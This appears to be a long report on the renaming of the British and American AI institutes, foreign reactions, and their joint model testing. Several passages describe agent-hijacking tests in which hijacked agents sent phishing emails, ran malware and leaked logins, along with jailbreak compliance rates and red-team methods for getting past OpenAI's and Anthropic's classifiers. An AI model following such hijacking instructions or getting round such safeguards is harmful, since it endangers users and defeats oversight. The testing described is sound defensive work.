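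The center's international duties changed more sharply. The center had been the first chair of the Network and had agreed to share information with Britain, yet Lutnick mentioned neither the Network nor any allied institute. He asked the center to protect American companies from foreign rules, which is ordinarily a job for diplomats and trade officials. The Network's founding members included the European Union, whose AI Act was the kind of law American officials had been complaining about. The center's staff could still compare test methods with their European colleagues, but they now also had to oppose regulation that those colleagues' governments might want. It is unclear how seriously Congress took this duty. The House committee's January 2026 summary of Lutnick's tasks includes the dominance of standards but leaves out the resistance to regulation.

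### Supporters and critics at home

Many Americans who had feared for the center were relieved. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, had warned in February that losing the technical staff would "gravely undermine" American leadership. In June he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to its continued work on security vulnerabilities and model evaluations, and urged lawmakers to give the center enough money and authority.

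Trade groups agreed with him. The Information Technology Industry Council thought voluntary testing would help innovation and national security, and it too asked for resources. The Business Software Alliance looked forward to learning "more about the details". Both groups had reason to like a government tester that could not compel their members to do anything. The worry about money was justified, because although the administration had proposed to maintain research funding for AI, it also wanted to cut NIST's budget, and the agency had lost key staff.

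Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote the day after the announcement that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory, because the center was to hold companies to national security standards without letting those standards limit them. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued more harshly that the new name marked a turn away from reducing long-term risk and holding companies accountable to the public, toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

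Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* extended the criticism to foreign policy. It read the center's duties on standards and foreign regulation as a sign that the center wanted "capture" of other countries' policies rather than collaboration, though it conceded that the old institute had also been a place for the United States to assert its dominance.

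Supporters and critics mostly focused on different parts of the same statement. Carson was right that the agreements and tests continued, and Carvao was right that the new duties served competition. Nothing in Lutnick's text replaced the earlier concern about harms that nobody could yet demonstrate. But Carvao's "above all" goes too far, because the statement keeps biological and chemical weapons among the center's main subjects. The administration's next document, published seven weeks later, complicates both views.

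### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, mentioned the center in more than a dozen recommendations. Some repeated Lutnick's list in stronger terms. The center was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The White House added nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to those covered, and urged federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work.

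The White House also looked further ahead than Lutnick, who had spoken of demonstrable risks. It warned of "novel national security risks in the near future" and argued that, because American developers were ahead, the dangers in their models would show what adversaries would soon have. By that reasoning, testing American models is a way to learn about future Chinese ones.

The new tasks fall into several groups:

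- Government use of AI: the center would help write guidelines so that agencies could run their own evaluations, and would host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.
- Protection of AI companies: it would help developers guard against hackers and insiders, and help draft standards for high-security data centers.
- Response to attacks and failures: it would work on incident response and help the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, set up a center for sharing information about AI threats.
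- Intelligence: it would join the intelligence agencies and others in collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects.
- Basic research: it would collaborate with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, on interpretability, control and robustness.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output, and robustness is the ability to withstand attacks. Including control made loss of control, which Lutnick had not mentioned, a research subject again. The White House presented it as a military problem, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict. Britain had also continued its work on loss of control under the heading of security.

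The plan also directed the center to study frontier models from China and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they followed Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. In the same plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

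Specialists in AI risk liked much of the plan. Bullock (2025) listed the section on evaluating frontier models first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, but cautioned that its value would depend on what agencies did with it. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the plan's research on interpretability and control in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*. However, all of the center's tasks were recommendations, and the plan gave it no money or legal authority.

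### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the center published the first large public product of its new mission, an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the industry that January by performing well at a low training cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the center did not need the company's permission to test them.

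According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies, covered hacking, software engineering, science and general knowledge, mathematics, resistance to attack, and political censorship. The center also compared costs and counted downloads.

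NIST's shorter *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December. It covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and compares the main capability scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
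| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That is a fair description of the hacking results, where the best American model solved about 80 percent more tasks than V3.1. The lead was about 22 percent in software engineering and barely one point on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. The results are therefore better evidence of GPT-5's dominance than of the American industry's as a whole.

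The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In the agent hijacking tests, an attacker used malicious instructions to try to divert an AI agent from a user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed these instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

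To measure censorship, the center asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models' answers contained four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models' answers. Kyle had said the British institute's staff would not make this kind of political judgment.

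Members of Congress noticed that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that Washington regards as a security threat.

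Eric Hartford, who develops AI models with their refusals removed, called the report "a political hit piece". His business depends on open-weight models, so he has an interest in the matter, but he also made specific objections to the report's method in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*.

Hartford accused the center of conflating the use of DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, with running a downloaded copy of the model at home, which sends no data anywhere. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the center tested downloaded copies. Its results on hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship therefore apply wherever a company runs the model. They are not evidence of spying, and Hartford was right that the center had found no backdoor, though NIST's announcement does not claim one.

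Hartford also complained that the center had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and so had blamed DeepSeek for a weakness common to open models. He was only half right, because the center's full report found that gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, was at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model and much harder to jailbreak. Still, one American model is weak evidence about open models in general. He also objected that the center looked only for Chinese political bias and never for an American equivalent. The only good answer to this is that the White House had ordered it that way.

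The cost comparison is also open to question. The center found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, but that result depends on which American model it chose as the match. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the center's warnings that the findings were preliminary and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The center added that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general", but Lutnick's summary included none of these caveats.

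Finally, Hartford objected that nobody outside the center could check its private benchmarks. Like the British institute's confidential methods, private questions keep developers from preparing a model for the test, but they also require readers to trust the center. Its later work gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026 NIST published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and DeepSeek 74. On PortBench, the center's own software test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 and DeepSeek 44. Either PortBench is a harder test or the public one overstates DeepSeek's ability, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing PortBench's questions.

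The same study is also the best evidence against the charge of propaganda. The center placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The center had published the opposite result on cost for V3.1 the previous autumn.

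## How other governments and analysts read the two changes

Foreign governments said very little in public about the renamings. Academics, think tanks, lobbyists and journalists said much more, but disagreed about what had happened. Some saw a retreat from safety. Others thought that politicians had relabelled bodies that would carry on much as before, or that Washington had turned a scientific office into a tool of competition. What other countries did with their own institutes gives limited help in choosing between these views, because nearly all of those countries had named their institutes before Britain renamed its own.

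### What officials said

The fullest official comment came from Kim Myuhng-joo, director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, in a series of interviews with MLex. On 5 June 2025, two days after Lutnick's statement, *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network* (Yoo, 2025) reported that Kim expected no major effect on the Network. Kim took the American change as a sign that the Trump administration wanted to keep or strengthen American dominance. He thought the word "center" expressed an ambition to put the agency at the center of the worldwide group and to keep leading its work on safety and trust.

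This was a generous guess, since Lutnick had not mentioned the Network, and it soon looked less likely. The members met in Canada in mid-July. Afterward, Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that Kim expected Britain to take over the leadership from the United States after November. Kim said the members had agreed to keep working together despite their diverging national approaches. They had also discussed a proposal to rename the Network following the British and American changes, but some members opposed it and it failed.

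In October, Kim said the institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats posed by the underlying models and toward malicious use, though he still thought cooperation was strong (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). When the Network dropped "safety" from its name that December, he described the decision as a response to rapid changes in AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*).

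Kim also made the best-known protest. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, quotes his reply to a question about the tensions: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The two positions are compatible, because misuse is a safety risk too. But Kim had an interest in playing down any trouble, because his institute was small and had much to gain from sharing work with larger ones. It was little more than six months old in June 2025 and had only 14 staff, according to *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

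Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, using the word "safety" that London and Washington had recently dropped, but the renamings did not come up in the press release or the press conference. In the Australian Government's *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, presented the decision as the delivery of a promise made in Seoul in 2024. Reporters asked about the budget, the starting date and an aluminum smelter, but not about the institute's name.

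Canada, Japan, Singapore, India, France and the European Commission do not appear to have commented publicly on either renaming. Their silence may mean that officials did not care about the names, or that they saw nothing to gain from criticizing the two governments with the best access to frontier models.

The closest thing to a Chinese response came from Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who speaks for China's counterpart body. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she poked fun at the title "AI Safety Institute" at a panel in Paris, days before Britain changed the name. A week after the change, Fu (2025) complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". She was objecting to the exclusion of countries from cooperation in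 general, so it would be a stretch to read this as a verdict on the British institute. She also no longer held government office.

### The names and duties that others chose

| Country or bloc | Body | Beginning | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Early 2024 | National institute for AI safety and evaluation |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | 2024 | Existing research center that took on the role of a safety institute |
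| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission, with duties under the AI Act |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Coalition of existing institutions |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research institute and hub for industry and academics |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Early 2025 | Coalition of existing institutions |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 31 January 2025 | Four existing public bodies under joint direction |
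| China | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | February 2025 | Coalition that represents China abroad |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced 25 November 2025 | New office in the industry department |

Only Australia chose its institute's name after both renamings. The other bodies that kept "safety" may simply have seen no reason to change their names. Even Australia's choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government had promised an "AI Safety Institute" 18 months earlier.

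In the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers said that the institute would advise on where laws might need updating and help ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law and with legal standards on fairness and transparency. By including fairness, Australia took up a topic close to the one that Kyle had disowned in Britain and that NIST had removed from its agreements with research partners. The institute has a budget of $29.9 million, according to the Australian commentary site hey.paris.

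France put "security" in the name of its AI institute, INESIA, two weeks before Britain did. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the government's data expert unit PEReN, and the national testing laboratory LNE. LNE (2025) describes INESIA's purposes as ensuring national security in AI and building public trust. The prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security leads it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to InDiplomacy. France inaugurated INESIA only 11 days after Trump took office, so the arrangement is unlikely to have been a gesture toward Washington.

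French ministers explained their institute mostly in terms of confidence. The government called it "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe) in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). The British institute had opened in 2023, so the claim is true only of the European Union.

South Korea's institute changed its work more than its name. When the institute opened, The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would lead research on AI abuse and loss of control. By 2025 it was also planning to map AI's risks to national security with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. CSIS argued that South Korea's AI law needed "a security-centered update", because even systems that the law treats as low-risk could threaten the state if someone misused them systematically. Kim also told Yoo that his institute would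 use a sharply larger budget in 2026 to expand testing.

Canada and Japan kept their institutes' names well into 2026. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, a report by 春夏冬 (2026) for a Japanese news site. The Japanese institute's official name writes the English word "safety" in Japanese characters, which distinguishes it from "security", another word Japanese has borrowed from English.

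In some languages, the British name change is hard to see in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and the French *sécurité* has a similar range. A Chinese official could easily have read the same name for the institute before and after the change.

China's counterpart has "safety" in its English name, but its Chinese name puts "development" first and calls it a research network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, found that the group's main function was to represent China in international discussions. The group showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its member institutions did, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest credited the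 group with a real concern about catastrophic risks, but thought the government had backed it largely to gain a place in those discussions.

By October 2025 the association still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. China was using the word "safety" without a state testing body behind it. Britain's institute still had the largest team of testers in the world after dropping the word, so an institute's name is a poor guide to what it can do.

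### Retreat from safety

Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, makes the fullest case that Britain and the United States have abandoned safety. She treats the refusal to sign the Paris declaration, the two renamings and the new instructions to NIST's partners as parts of one policy. She defines safety and security much as the British government did in 2023, and security is by far the narrower term. In her view, a body that moves from safety to security therefore gives up most of the issues it was covering.

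Rachovitsa's argument about evidence is her most persuasive. Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, but researchers have to study a risk before they can demonstrate it. If a government funds research only on proven harms, the others will stay speculative, and officials can then cite the lack of proof as a reason to ignore them. She adds that some neglected harms, such as those to users' psychological health, already have documented cases.

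She also notes that the British institute removed phrases such as "societal impacts", "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material. She sees this as more than a change in style, because fairness and accountability are among the principles that governments adopted through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and through UNESCO.

Rachovitsa overstates her case on Britain. She writes that both bodies "now focus only on security risks" and doubts that the British research agenda leaves much room for societal resilience and human influence. But both are among the agenda's risk areas, and the institute kept publishing research on social effects. Its alignment fund is also hard to fit into her definition of security. She is right about bias. Her point about demonstrable risks applies well to Lutnick's text, though the White House put research on control back on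 the American center's agenda seven weeks later.

Rachovitsa asks whether other states will fill the gap, but most cannot do it soon. She describes the British institute as the only well-resourced one and names the United States and Singapore as the others that have built partnerships with leading AI companies. South Korea's 14 employees and Australia's new office can keep working on subjects such as fairness, but they can do little to test an unreleased American model unless its developer gives them access.

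The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, thought the British change left the institute too focused on risk. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow AI risk. She would have turned the body into an "AI Solutions Institute", a hub for good practice in using the technology. Another critic had concluded from the same press release that Britain was leaving AI risk behind.

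### New labels on old work

Those who expected little to change paid more attention to the staff and their tasks than to the names. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation took this position on Britain four months before he applied it to the American center. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Carson argued that safety and security belong together, since a country cannot be secure when its AI is unsafe. At that point, he could only hope that the British institute's work would continue.

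Partner governments were mostly willing to work with the British institute after its renaming. The Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* announced that the Australian AI Safety Institute and the British AI Security Institute had agreed to share information on new capabilities and do joint research on testing. The ministers used "safety and security" throughout without explaining the difference. According to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, issued on 13 October 2026, the Canadian and British institutes recommitted to working together. They planned to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and to work on societal resilience, a phrase Rachovitsa had called obscure.

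The British institute's tools also spread beyond Britain's allies, regardless of the institute's name. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, to study frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, and published the results around July 2025. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's opinion that the Chinese work was converging with British and American evaluations in the risks it studied and the methods it used.

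The OECD went further than Carson. Its *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, explains the new name as a sign of "a broader mandate" covering both safety and security. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of work on bias, and the institute's remit had included both subjects from the start. The entry also dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early, so it is better evidence of how a routine official summary came to describe the change than of the change itself.

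The idea that renaming protected the institutes from hostile politicians fits the United States much better than Britain. The American center answered to a new administration, and its staff had feared for their jobs. In Britain, the Labour government that renamed the institute had been in power since July 2024 and had shown no sign of wanting to close it. If the British name was a form of protection, it was aimed mostly at politicians in Washington.

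Foreign observers were less sure that the American center had survived intact. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues listed uncertainty about its future among the obstacles to Chinese engagement with the United States. Later that year hey.paris still called it "gutted", although the feared mass firing had not happened. Rachovitsa points out that the United States did not take part in the Network's second and third joint testing exercises, which also gave foreigners fewer chances to watch the Americans at work.

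### An instrument of competition

The argument that Washington had built a competitive weapon rests on the duties Lutnick gave the center, above all resisting foreign regulation. Broadband Breakfast described that task as an attempt to take the administration's deregulation "global". NIST still listed the duties on regulation and standards after the center changed its name again in autumn 2026, and its published assessments now include one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

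Testing bodies in countries with their own AI laws have reason to worry about the change to the American center. The EU's AI Office helps to apply the AI Act, and Australia's institute is supposed to advise on new legislation. If the Australian government acted on that advice and an American company objected, the center's staff could have a duty to side with the company against a partner institute. The American test results might be sound, but the Australians would have to wonder why the center had chosen to run and publish those tests.

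Kim's remark about dominance is part of this argument, but he drew a milder conclusion. He accepted that the United States wanted to lead and assumed it would do so through the Network. The United States did not leave the Network. The Australian Department of Industry lists it among those represented at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, alongside the European Commission, six weeks after Lutnick's statement. But attending a meeting takes much less work than running tests with other countries, which the United States had stopped doing within the Network.

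China's competition with the United States predated the American institute's new name. The Biden administration had launched the Network in November 2024 without China as a member. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, presented the Chinese association as a way for China to take the seat it had missed. In March 2025, while the American center was still called a safety institute, Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling or transferring technology to the organizations on it. The rules do not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expected them to discourage technical exchange with the academy, one of the association's main members.

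So Lutnick did not start the rivalry with China by renaming the center. His statement was a bigger departure in its treatment of allies.

### Why the British and American changes got different readings

Many commentators treated the two changes as one story. Axios (2025), which reported the British change from unnamed sources a day before Kyle's speech, linked it to the Trump administration's turn away from safety and to Vance's remark in Paris about "hand-wringing about safety". Rachovitsa describes Britain as aligning itself with American priorities. Britain renamed its institute almost four months before Lutnick's Commerce Department renamed the American one, so it may have followed American speeches but could not have copied the American renaming.

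Partner governments had better reasons to distinguish the two changes. In the written statement published by UK Parliament, Kyle promised to share the institute's research with "our allies", while Lutnick made no promise to allied institutes. Britain continued to take part in the Network's joint tests and helped lead them, and it signed new agreements with Canada and Australia under the new name. The British institute also kept its initials, which made the change easy to overlook. When the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research center in Sydney, welcomed Australia's plans, it listed Britain, the United States and Japan as countries with institutes that address AI risks, but did not mention that two of the institutes had been renamed.

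Britain was nevertheless more active than the United States in removing "safety" from the Network's shared vocabulary. Rachovitsa attributes the failed proposal of July 2025 to both countries, while Yoo says Britain led the calls that succeeded in December. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the members had made the British institute the Network's coordinator at the same time.

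## Joint testing from February 2025 to summer 2026

The British and American institutes kept testing models together after both had changed their names. In 2025 they mostly attacked the safeguards of American models, with deeper access than in 2024. In July 2026 they assessed a Chinese model. The Network ran two joint exercises in 2025, both without the United States, and then moved on to writing guidance for testers.

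### Attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

On 12 September 2025, three months after Lutnick's statement, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how the two institutes had looked for weaknesses in the protections around its models. In late 2024 the institutes had mainly measured what new models could do, and had published the scores themselves.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two governments worked on different problems. In July the US center examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Its staff used early access to learn about the system's design, then attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked their use. When they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker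 could have taken over the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

From May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, the UK institute looked for ways to get OpenAI's models to help with biological misuse. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for abuse. OpenAI also switched off individual protections and its system for banning suspicious accounts during the tests. Unlike ordinary attackers, who would see only a refusal, the testers could therefore tell which protection had stopped an attack.

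The British team attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the team attacked again. The two met about once a week. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards for many different requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI re-engineered parts of the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its classifiers, the filters that pick out harmful text. OpenAI reports that the institute thought the safeguards much stronger by the end. A universal attack then required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

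Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor for jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected one and refine it against each added layer of protection. It also gave them design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. In critical periods the teams were in touch every day.

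The government testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests from the classifiers, and they built software that automatically improved its own attacks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses one by one. One universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weakness, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards.

This work was less of a joint test than the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both teams worked on ChatGPT Agent, but on separate risks, and Anthropic credited "government red-teamers" without saying which government had found what. The public information comes mainly from what the two companies chose to disclose, with almost no figures, and companies are most willing to describe weaknesses they have already fixed. UK AISI later said that its biosecurity work with both developers had found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the testers had much more access than in 2024, when the institutes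 had complained of a short testing period. They worked on the same safeguards for months, so the companies had time to fix problems and have the fixes checked.

The joint work suited both institutes, though they justified it differently. CAISI (2025) wrote that President Trump had asked it to protect the private sector from AI security risks, and that it had gathered scientists "to protect American AI innovations". It acknowledged that it had done the evaluations in partnership with the British institute. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* said the work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help the leading developers secure their systems.

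The two institutes kept working together. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents a paper that both institutes wrote with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers, using data from a public contest in which participants attacked AI agents. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. According to CAISI (2026), Moonshot planned to make the model open-weight by 27 July. UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

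The two institutes' published joint tests from 2024 covered only American models. By testing Kimi K3, the British institute helped with a task that Lutnick had added to the American center's duties, assessing adversaries' AI. It also had its own reason to run the test, because Kyle had promised in Munich that it would test models from any country. The institutes kept cooperating on unreleased American models until September 2026, when the Trump administration asked developers to withhold those models from the British, but it had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

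### The technology agreement

Six days after the companies published their accounts, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, has one clause on the institutes, under which they were to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by working towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, improving their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff.

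The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is fair, because the deal's clause on the partnership omits the joint testing and information sharing in the April 2024 memorandum. The word "safety" occurs only once in the deal, in a passage on nuclear energy. Most of the other AI clauses are about joint research, "pro-innovation" policy, and exports of chips, data centers and models. "Strengthens" is harder to defend, because the deal committed no one to any spending and was not legally binding. It left existing agreements in place, so its looser wording did not reduce what the institutes could already do.

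The clause also depended on trade, because the memorandum was to operate only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate deal about tariffs and market access. Washington invoked that condition within three months. Officials confirmed on 15 December 2025 that the United States had suspended the agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), and the British side said the Americans had pressed for concessions on trade matters outside the technology partnership. TRT World reported that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, wanted "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work resumed.

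In February 2026 officials tentatively restarted work, but on nuclear technology and a possible fusion summit, according to a Financial Times report cited by Christy for Reuters. In late October, Kirkwood (2026) still called the revival partial in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The governments had not settled their disputes over Britain's online safety rules and its 2 percent tax on the British revenues of large digital companies.

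The institutes tested Kimi K3 during this dispute, so their technical work evidently did not depend on the agreement. It is unclear whether the suspension delayed the planned staff exchanges.

### A safety test in ten languages

The Network's exercise on languages dates from 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The American institute, which had helped lead the pilot in November 2024, did not take part. The new name cannot explain its absence, because Lutnick renamed the institute almost four months later. The change of administration in January is a more likely cause.

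*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. They translated 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, in whole or in part, into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They then gave the resulting prompts, more than 6,000 in all, to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model graded every answer as acceptable or not, and people fluent in the language then graded the same answers. Where the grades differed, the human grade counted.

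On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. The teams did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, English did worse than other languages on privacy, scoring 8 points below the best of them for one model and 14 points below for the other.

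The automated grader disagreed with the humans on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. The most common disagreement occurred when a model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. Testers routinely use models as graders, so an error of this size in such an ordinary situation is a more important finding than any of the scores.

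Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test in Canada, where the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite, so graders had to recognise polite evasions as refusals. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture, not just translate them. The results came from a single run per language, with few graders for most languages, so small differences between scores mean little.

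### A test of AI agents, step by step

In the next exercise, published on 17 July 2025 to accompany the Vancouver meeting, the members tested agents instead of chatbots. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole method in detail.

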